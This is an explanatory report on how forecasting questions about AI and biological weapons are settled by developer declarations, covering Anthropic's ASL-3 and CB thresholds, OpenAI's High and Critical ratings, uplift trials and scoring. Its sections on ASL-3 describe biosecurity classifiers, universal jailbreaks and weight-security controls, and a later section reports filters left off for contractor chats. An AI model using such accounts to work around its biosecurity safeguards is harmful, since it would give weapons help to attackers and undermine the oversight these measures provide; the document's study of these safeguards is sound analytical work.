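# Resolving forecasting questions on AI and biological weapons by developer declarations and government findings

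## How forecasting questions are settled, and why those on AI and biological weapons use official statements

A forecasting question is a question about a future event that people answer with a probability. It comes with written rules for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. Researchers, companies and public bodies gather these answers through surveys, tournaments and websites. Some of the questions are about whether AI systems, chiefly the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are making biological weapons easier to build. Many of the people who write these questions use an official statement to settle them, usually from the company that developed the model and sometimes from a government, rather than waiting for an attack.

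In December 2024, the public forecasting site Metaculus opened a typical question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), about whether OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would report by the end of 2025 that a model had scored High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk before the company added any protections. High was the third of four levels on OpenAI's scale. The question came from a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median answer as 30%. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating one of its models as High, and the question resolved Yes.

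A question's resolution criteria are the written conditions under which it resolves Yes, No or to a value. Here they consist of a company, a deadline, a risk category and a level. The resolution source is the document or body whose statement decides the matter, here OpenAI's own reports. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters agree to be scored by the text as written. If two careful readers interpret the text differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant could say definitely if the criteria came true. "Will AI help someone build a biological weapon?" fails because the clairvoyant would first have to ask how much help counts. "Will OpenAI report a High score by 31 December 2025?"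 comes much closer to passing.

Some questions end without a result. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Forecasters receive no score in either case. A related question in the same survey, on OpenAI's risk level for persuasion, was annulled (often shown as N/A) because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so there was no longer a level to report.

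When a question does resolve, the forecaster gets a score. A common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if the answer is Yes and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it is No. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so the median respondent did worse on the OpenAI question than someone who answered 50%. But one result is weak evidence of poor judgment. If the true chance was 30%, a 30% forecast would average 0.21 over many such questions, and no other forecast would do better. A forecast of 10%, for example, would average 0.25.

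The formula has no term for whether the model was dangerous. If OpenAI had built a highly capable model but not disclosed it until 2026, the outcome would have been 0.

### Why an attack seldom settles the question

Most people want to know whether AI will make possible an attack that would otherwise have failed or never have begun. Such attacks are too rare to make good forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

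That is a fivefold difference, but it would take a very long time to detect from experience. Ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% likely at the lower rate and 86% likely at the higher one. In each year without one, the forecaster who said 0.3% would beat the one who said 1.5% by only about 0.0002 on the Brier score. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) notes that tournaments have not yet been able to assess accuracy on low-probability questions about long-run risks, and that averaging raw scores can hide skill on rare events. Even for a question with a lower damage threshold, Metaculus' *When will a biological attack against crops or livestock* (100 deaths or $1 billion in losses), the median forecast of a small group was 2052.

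If an epidemic does occur, someone must establish where it came from. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) resolves Yes only if there is either broad scientific consensus and at least two declarations from suitable sources, or a credible admission by whoever engineered the organism. Because the findings may never be conclusive, the organisers accept "highly likely". They exclude any finding on the origins of COVID-19.

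All that effort goes into showing that people engineered the organism, not that they used AI to do it. Settling a question about AI's role would also take evidence of which model the attackers used and what they got from it. A state programme would keep that secret, and a group running a downloaded model on its own computers would leave no record with the developer. On Metaculus, such a question could easily resolve as Ambiguous.

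Complete chat logs would still leave a gap, because the attackers might have managed without the model. Researchers call the difference that AI makes uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They propose measuring it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

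A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with AI as without it. If people without AI never succeed, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that AI has made a new kind of actor capable. A real attack provides, at most, the numerator, which is how well people did with AI.

Controlled trials can measure how people perform both with and without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe one that the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 novices over eight weeks. Those with internet access alone completed the three core laboratory tasks 6.6% of the time, compared with 5.2% for those who also had language models from the summer of 2025. The ratio was about 0.8, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes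 in either group, the trial could have missed a real effect.

A trial like this would be a reasonable resolution source if someone ran it regularly. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that large studies of this kind can take months, while companies keep releasing new models. They also note that for ethical reasons these studies can only use safe stand-in tasks, and that companies' methods differ too much for comparison.

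Another objection to questions about attacks is that they could give someone a reason to cause harm in order to be proved right. Metaculus discourages such questions but allows exceptions where the public interest is clear.

Forecasters therefore look for nearer events that bear on the distant outcome. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding informative questions, gives the example of nuclear safety in 2050. Counts of weapons, power plants and accidents in the next few years would help to show whether safety is improving or worsening. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a procedure for finding such questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three top generalist forecasters, drew 75 questions from the interviews, and estimated how much people would learn about a far-off catastrophe from the answer to each. For AI and biological weapons, a developer's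 announcement that its model has become dangerous is an obvious candidate.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Developers make such announcements under safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing policies that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. Twelve companies, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

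Most of these frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer describes how a model might contribute to a disaster, then defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which that danger would call for stronger protection. It tests its models, and if one reaches the threshold or comes too close, the developer must guard the model's files more tightly against theft and restrict what users can get from the model. Many of the frameworks also include conditions for stopping deployment or development if the protections are not ready.

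Biological thresholds are essentially claims about uplift, but they differ in whom the model helps and what the help is measured against. Two companies can therefore mean different things when they announce that a model has crossed a biological threshold. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic's CBRN-3 meant significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy a weapon. OpenAI's High meant giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold was based on added expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI.

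Question writers rely on official statements largely for practical reasons. Metaculus turns down most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and finding one sentence in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, takes less than that. The developer also has test results and versions of the model without safeguards that few outsiders see. Questions of this kind are therefore becoming more common. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) concerns CBRN level 4, the step above CBRN-3, and stays open until 2036. *AI and Biological Risk*, on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, uses developers' threshold reports as indicators in a timeline of what AI can do for would-be attackers.

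### Five tests of a resolution source

A statement used to settle a forecasting question, whether from a developer or anyone else, should be public, dated, specific, stable in meaning, and independent of those whose conduct is being forecast.

A public source is one that any forecaster can read and check. A confidential briefing to a government may contain better evidence than a system card, but it is no use for resolving a question because forecasters can't check it.

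The date matters because nearly every question has a deadline. A developer may test a model in one month, reach a conclusion in the next and publish it in a third, and outsiders can usually see only the publication. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* has a deadline of 21 May 2027, and it could resolve No because Anthropic publishes its next risk report late.

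The same question resolves Yes only with a formal statement that a model has crossed one of Anthropic's next thresholds, or with the activation of equivalent safeguards. In a November 2026 stock-market filing, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, judged that this did not count because the declaration covered the company as a whole and named no model. A good source identifies the model, the threshold and the finding. This can be difficult because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave the developer considerable discretion.

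The persuasion question ran into trouble because its terms were not stable. The Metaculus question on CBRN level 4 has almost a decade left to run, and Anthropic has already moved to thresholds named CB-1 and CB-2. A term can also stay in use while its definition changes, which is harder to notice.

Developers' declarations plainly fail the test of independence. OpenAI decides which category its own model belongs in and bears the consequences of that decision, whereas NASA publishes a global temperature as an outside observer. The Future of Life Institute found that genuinely independent audits were sometimes missing too. A source that fails this test can still be usable, provided forecasters understand that they are predicting how the company will judge the model as well as how the model will behave.

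### A forecast of what an organisation will say

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* distinguishes two kinds of question. In some, forecasters care about the source itself, as when they predict when the World Health Organization will declare a pandemic over. In others, the source is a convenient stand-in for the truth, as NASA is for the hottest year on record. Metaculus assumes a question is of the second kind unless its author specifies otherwise. If a source becomes unusable, Metaculus staff try to find an equivalent. This works for temperatures, which several agencies measure, but works badly for a High rating, which only OpenAI can issue.

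In the checklist, Metaculus also warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words. One of its examples of a poor question is whether any US federal body would conclude by June 2022 that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. People under pressure over a statement tend to make it vague, and forecasters then dispute whether it counts. Metaculus makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms. Capability thresholds are an attempt to provide such terms, which is the best argument for basing questions on them.

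Even so, official statements can understate or overstate what a model can do. A developer may be slow to test a model or to publish the results. It may also take precautions before it knows whether the model is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes companies that released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a weaker claim than having found it. Two forecasters can therefore give the same 30% forecast, and receive the same Brier score, when one expects a dangerous model from a company reluctant to declare it and the other expects a harmless model from a company likely to declare a risk as a precaution.

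Respondents to the 2025 survey seem to have mixed judgments about OpenAI with judgments about the technology. Based on the reasons they gave, Epoch AI thought some had overestimated OpenAI's incentive to underreport. It thought the larger error was that respondents had underestimated uplift, and it named GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, as one that seemed to have met the threshold. Epoch AI may well be right about GPT-5.2, but the question's Yes resolution could not establish that. OpenAI's declaration came in the same summer as the models Active Site tested, and novices using those models did no better than novices who had only the internet.

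## What AI developers have declared about biological capability

In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both put new biological protections into force, but neither said that its model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. Both chose precautionary treatment, which means handling a model as if it had crossed a threshold without finding that it has. A capability determination is a firmer statement by the developer that a model has or has not crossed the threshold. Both companies have also made determinations about biology, but most of these were that a model was still below some level.

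### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required the new protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the accompanying report, explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for them and calls the step "a precautionary measure".

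The threshold was CBRN-3, which concerns help given to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic measured that help against what people could have done with the tools available in 2023.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to apply the stronger ASL-3 standard if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but it expected later models to come close. After that launch, it decided to protect its next most advanced model more heavily without waiting for a finding that this was necessary. It also wanted to have the protections ready early and expected to improve them through use.

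Anthropic's action in May 2025 was therefore a safeguard activation. The company put into force the protections linked to a threshold, regardless of what it had determined about the model. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. In a later account, it still described the activation as "a precautionary decision".

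Anthropic was more definite about what its models could not do. It determined that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next standard up, which was meant for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. It also determined that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, could keep the older ASL-2 protections.

### The tests on Claude Opus 4

The hesitant wording partly follows from the kind of test Anthropic used. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is below a threshold, while a high score only means that Anthropic can no longer be sure it is. Rule-in tests can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but they are harder to run and typically involve trials with people. Anthropic prioritized rule-out tests, so the most likely bad result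 was that it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

It did run one trial with people. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric. The internet group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Using the ratio from the previous section:

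U = 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic reports an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. Its threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more (or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8) would create significant additional risk. The model was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

These figures are rough, and across the ranges given for the two averages, the ratio runs from 1.3 to 6.3. The trial could not have shown a ratio of 5, because the internet group's measured average was 25% and a perfect score would have been only four times that. Every plan, including those written with Claude Opus 4, had critical failures.

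The other scored tests did not agree with each other either:

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: uplift over internet alone | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1, several attempts | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, several attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
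| Weapons knowledge: questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

In the virology tasks, a model used software tools to work through a multi-step problem covering design and laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 passed the rule-in bar on one task and scored in the middle zone on the other. On the knowledge questions, it scored far below the bar and answered one fewer question correctly than Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

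Claude Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks. Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation in that case, but the company determined that the model was below the threshold. No formula connected the scores to the decisions, so a forecaster who had known every number in the table in advance would still have had to guess how Anthropic would weigh them.

Expert opinion seems to have mattered a good deal. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days of adversarial testing, or red-teaming. They reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk at some steps toward a weapon, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

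Anthropic tested its models on a set of difficult virology questions with images and treated the average score of expert virologists, 22.1%, as the threshold. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded that threshold and been released without ASL-3 protections, so the test was no longer useful for deciding whether a model needed them.

The planning trial is limited evidence of uplift because participants only produced documents. Anthropic acknowledges that such trials are much weaker proxies for real situations, where attackers also need materials, persistence and practical skill. Active Site's laboratory trial tested some of that practical skill and found no significant benefit to novices. The two results are compatible, since a model could make people much better at writing a plan without making them noticeably better at carrying it out.

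The CBRN label is also broader than the evidence Anthropic published for ASL-3, which was almost entirely about biology. The company ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States. It worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological risks but did not publish the results.

### The protections under ASL-3

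ASL-3 covers both what users can get from a model and how well the company guards the model itself. The rules on use were meant only to prevent Claude from helping with long, multi-step work on CBRN weapons. Anthropic did not try to suppress single facts that anyone can look up. It was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards and let an attacker keep extracting help.

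The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check what users send and what Claude writes, and block harmful material as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic backed them up with slower monitoring after the event, payments to outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and surveillance of forums and black markets where jailbreaks might circulate. If someone found a new jailbreak, the company aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks. Organisations with legitimate reasons to do sensitive work could apply for exemptions.

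The security rules protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run Claude without these restrictions. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people had to approve access to the weights. The company also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are large, this limit gives staff more time to notice a theft.

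All of this was in force whether or not Claude Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic knew it had switched the classifiers on but was unsure it needed them, so the activation was much easier to establish than the suspected capability that prompted it.

### OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to "reach 'High' levels of capability in biology". It placed its existing models, including o3, below High.

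OpenAI had nevertheless already introduced early versions of the planned protections on o3 and many other models. These included training models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions, monitoring for suspicious biological requests, and blocking answers its filters flagged as unsafe. Stronger safeguards alone were therefore not a sign that OpenAI had classified a model as High. OpenAI also acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

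OpenAI made the expected classification 29 days later, on 17 July, for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web, run programs and carry out tasks over many steps. The company announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had "decided to treat this launch as High" in biology and chemistry and was activating the associated safeguards. It added that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm.

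OpenAI's own tests showed little sudden change:

- **Virology troubleshooting.** On 350 questions about failed laboratory work, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%.
- **Published protocols.** On 108 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, it scored higher than earlier models but below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs.
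- **Practical knowledge.** On questions about things that people usually learn only by doing the work, every model tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile. None beat 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answers.
- **Long written answers.** On questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat, ChatGPT agent scored above 20% at each stage, and so did o3 when it could browse the web.

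Outside testers found a larger difference between ChatGPT agent and o3. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, judged ChatGPT agent to be about as good as o3 on tasks where searching and comparing sources helped little, and better where it helped more. On ten very hard biology questions that relied on literature searches, ChatGPT agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. However, SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two compare on biology questions in general. ChatGPT agent failed on 15 hard virology questions, as o3 had.

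OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model without safeguards. They gave it an average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They thought it could significantly help users, particularly graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. But they thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgment, and that some of the model's mistakes could set back a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI defines High capability by help to novices, while the experts' clearest evidence of uplift was for people with laboratory experience.

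OpenAI explained that its previous models had been "on the cusp" of High, and that it believed individually minor improvements since then could together carry a model across the threshold. This is a reasonable way to handle a gradual change, but it means that no single result in July 2025 marked the crossing. OpenAI's published scores would have supported drawing the line one model earlier or later about equally well.

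### Classifications in 2026

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* covers Claude Opus 4.1, an update of Claude Opus 4. It includes tests for ruling out ASL-4, the next level, and additional automated tests for ASL-3. By 2026 Anthropic had replaced the CBRN thresholds with two that cover only chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

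Anthropic made a precautionary judgement on CB-1 and a definite one on CB-2 for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company wrote that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", adding that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold. It noted that Claude Opus 5 was broadly more capable than models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it had already treated conservatively in this way. On CB-2, it wrote, "We have determined that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold."

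More than a year after ASL-3 came into force, Anthropic was still treating a model as if it had crossed the lower threshold, without saying that it had. The company has little reason to settle the matter. Anthropic says that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the necessary protections are in place, and that it may then discuss the determination in less detail. It may also omit demanding studies such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. A forecasting question that resolves only if Anthropic confirms CB-1 could therefore stay open indefinitely, even as the company's models improve.

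OpenAI's wording was less consistent. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that the model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry. A few paragraphs later it wrote that it was "treating" GPT-6 Astra as High, that the model should "precautionarily be treated as High", and that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Someone who read only the first sentence would record a capability determination. Precautionary treatment is the better reading, because the detailed section describes it that way and gives OpenAI's reasons.

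Those reasons came mainly from four tests. GPT-6 Astra often refused to answer, which could hide what it knew, so OpenAI also calculated scores that counted every refusal as a correct answer:

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
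| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts GPT-6 Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. The model passes one of the three, the practical-knowledge test, only if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI describes the figures adjusted in this way as a conservative upper bound, which suits a company deciding whether to take precautions but is less helpful to a forecaster who wants a best estimate. The company also thought that two of the three tests the model passed might have become too easy to be informative, and it was considering retiring them. The third was virology troubleshooting, on which OpenAI's models had been beating average human scores since before the High decision.

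SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra were also mixed. The model scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. It scored 65.9% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the very hard biology questions, it scored 61.6%, below Sol's 67.6%.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It rated both High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, found mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change" in biological capabilities. The High rating now covers everything from ChatGPT agent in July 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra, so another High rating would be very weak evidence of whether the risk had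 grown.

### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Chinese developers

Statements from companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI could also settle a question about "any developer", but it is easy to confuse evidence about tests with evidence about declarations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025. Only Anthropic had published a trial measuring how much its model helped people, the planning trial for Claude Opus 4. The entry for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI was "None".

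The other six companies could still have made usable declarations without running a trial. OpenAI has "None" in the comparison, but in the same month it classified ChatGPT agent as High using question sets and expert assessments. Any of the others could have done something similar. A resolver would have to check each company's model cards and risk reports, including any warnings that a model is approaching a threshold, and allow for differences between the companies' thresholds.

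### Whether anyone has declared the upper level

None of the Anthropic and OpenAI classifications described here puts a model over the upper biological threshold, which is Critical for OpenAI and CB-2 for Anthropic. The closest thing to a detailed public test for Critical is OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches that level if it can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicted the results of laboratory experiments from partial data. GPT-6 Astra missed the threshold on all four, scoring 0.528 against 0.600, 0.40 against 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75 on the three tests where higher is better, and 12.58 against 9.40 on the one where lower is better. OpenAI concluded that the model did "not need to be treated as Critical".

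The thresholds for these tests were preliminary. Three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It expected to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learned more. A future Critical rating could therefore result from a revised test or a better model.

OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra "meets" its upper-level Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and did not use the precautionary language it uses for biology. One likely reason is that the company could watch the model break into software, but can test biological weapons capability only through harmless substitutes.

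Claude Mythos 5 is the difficult case for Anthropic. The company considers it stronger than Claude Opus 5 on novel weapons, and it received its own CB-2 judgment in 2026. Anyone resolving a question about every model would need to read that judgment closely and also check specialised systems, such as the life-science model described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). OpenAI used the same four experiment-prediction tests for that model.

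The table lists the main Anthropic and OpenAI statements in order. It includes determinations that a model is below a threshold alongside the precautionary classifications, because the two often come from the same document.

| Date | Developer | Model | Threshold | Wording | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 (ASL-3) | "could not rule out the need" | Not determined; precautionary |
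| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-4 | "does not require" | Determined |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | CBRN-3 (ASL-3) | "does not meet the ASL-3 bar" | Determined, with more testing planned |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI | Upcoming models | High | "We expect" | A forecast |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI | o3 and other current models | High | "remain below" | Stated without qualification |
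| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | High | "decided to treat" | No "definitive evidence"; precautionary |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 | "treat the model as having" | Difficult to say "with full confidence" |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | CB-2 | "does not cross" | Determined |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | High | "determined", but also "treating" | Precautionary; laboratory studies may change it |
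| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | "does not need to be treated as Critical" | Concluded from four tests with preliminary thresholds |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | High | High rating, as reported by EconoTimes | Rating only |

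## Choosing which event the question should name

Bettors on Manifold disagreed about whether Anthropic's announcement of 22 May 2025 justified resolving a question Yes. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions, and the person who wrote a question usually settles it. The question, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, resolved Yes the day after the announcement. One bettor objected that Anthropic had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and that the question was about the model's capabilities, not the safety measures around it. The reply was that a model is ASL-3 if the ASL-3 precautions have to be deployed for it.

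"The model reached the threshold" can refer to different events. It can mean that the developer determined the model had the capability, treated the model as having it as a precaution, or activated safeguards. Anthropic's announcement did not include a capability determination. The question's author had promised only to use "best judgment" and give Anthropic's statements a lot of weight, so either answer would have been within the rules.

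The ASL label made the problem worse because its meaning changed. When Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023, it applied the term to both models and safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the term has referred only to safeguards since October 2024. The Manifold question quoted the 2023 definition, so people were still betting on whether a model would be ASL-3 after Anthropic had officially stopped using the term that way.

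### The case for and against each event

A capability determination comes closest to what most forecasters care about, which is what the model can do. It is also the hardest to get, so a question that requires one can resolve No every year even as models become more dangerous.

Precautionary treatment is easier to forecast because developers do announce it, normally in a system card that names the model and the threshold. The first announcement is informative because it means the developer can no longer show that its models are safely below the threshold. Later announcements add much less information. For example, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it would place the model in CB-1 by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, partly because it had not ruled out CB-1 for earlier models.

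Safeguard activation is the right event to name if the question is whether protections exist. Outsiders can check some of this, because users notice when a model refuses a request or hands it to another model. But activation is a poor guide to capability, as OpenAI's early protections on o3 showed.

A developer can also activate safeguards without applying them to all use of a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. During those eleven months, a question about whether Anthropic had activated the safeguards would have had a different answer from one about whether they covered all use of the model.

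### Claude Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic took the precaution and activated the safeguards at the same time. But a year later, it added safeguards meant for a threshold that it had just concluded its model did not cross.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend important software. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, as it had with earlier models. It concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

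CB-2 covers every stage from designing a novel weapon to releasing it, and Anthropic defines its terms in the policy's footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the world-leading specialists whom the model would replace could number in the hundreds. The weapon must be capable of causing harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline for comparison is, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the release.

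The strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 came from a tabletop exercise on a harmless problem. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Each two-person team had 16 hours over two days to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered strain of the fungus that causes rice blast. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on rice blast resistance or the fungus itself. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, about 36 times as long.

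Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to be sure. If all the teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The result fits Anthropic's explanation, but it could also have happened if the specialists had kept a modest advantage. Because every team had the model, the exercise also could not show how far apart they would have been without it.

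Other tests pointed the same way:

- **Virus shells.** Mythos 5 predicted whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would still assemble, using 1,000 unpublished sequences from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. It had the best median score in every version of the test. Earlier models did worse when Anthropic gave them potentially misleading training data, but Mythos 5 held steady, which the company took as a sign of better scientific judgment.
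- **RNA design.** On another Dyno task, Mythos 5 beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at designing RNA sequences and the 90th percentile at predicting how well sequences would work.
- **Expert red-teaming.** Experts described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had evaluated. Several said it did work that they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

Anthropic describes both Dyno tests as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient. A team with a model that excels at these tasks could still fail at the rest of a weapons project.

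Among the model's weaknesses, Anthropic gave most weight to two. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to make designs too complicated. It also had poor strategic judgment. It accepted whatever framing the user supplied, carried out plans in which it had already identified flaws, and gave optimistic timelines that reviewers repeatedly made it revise.

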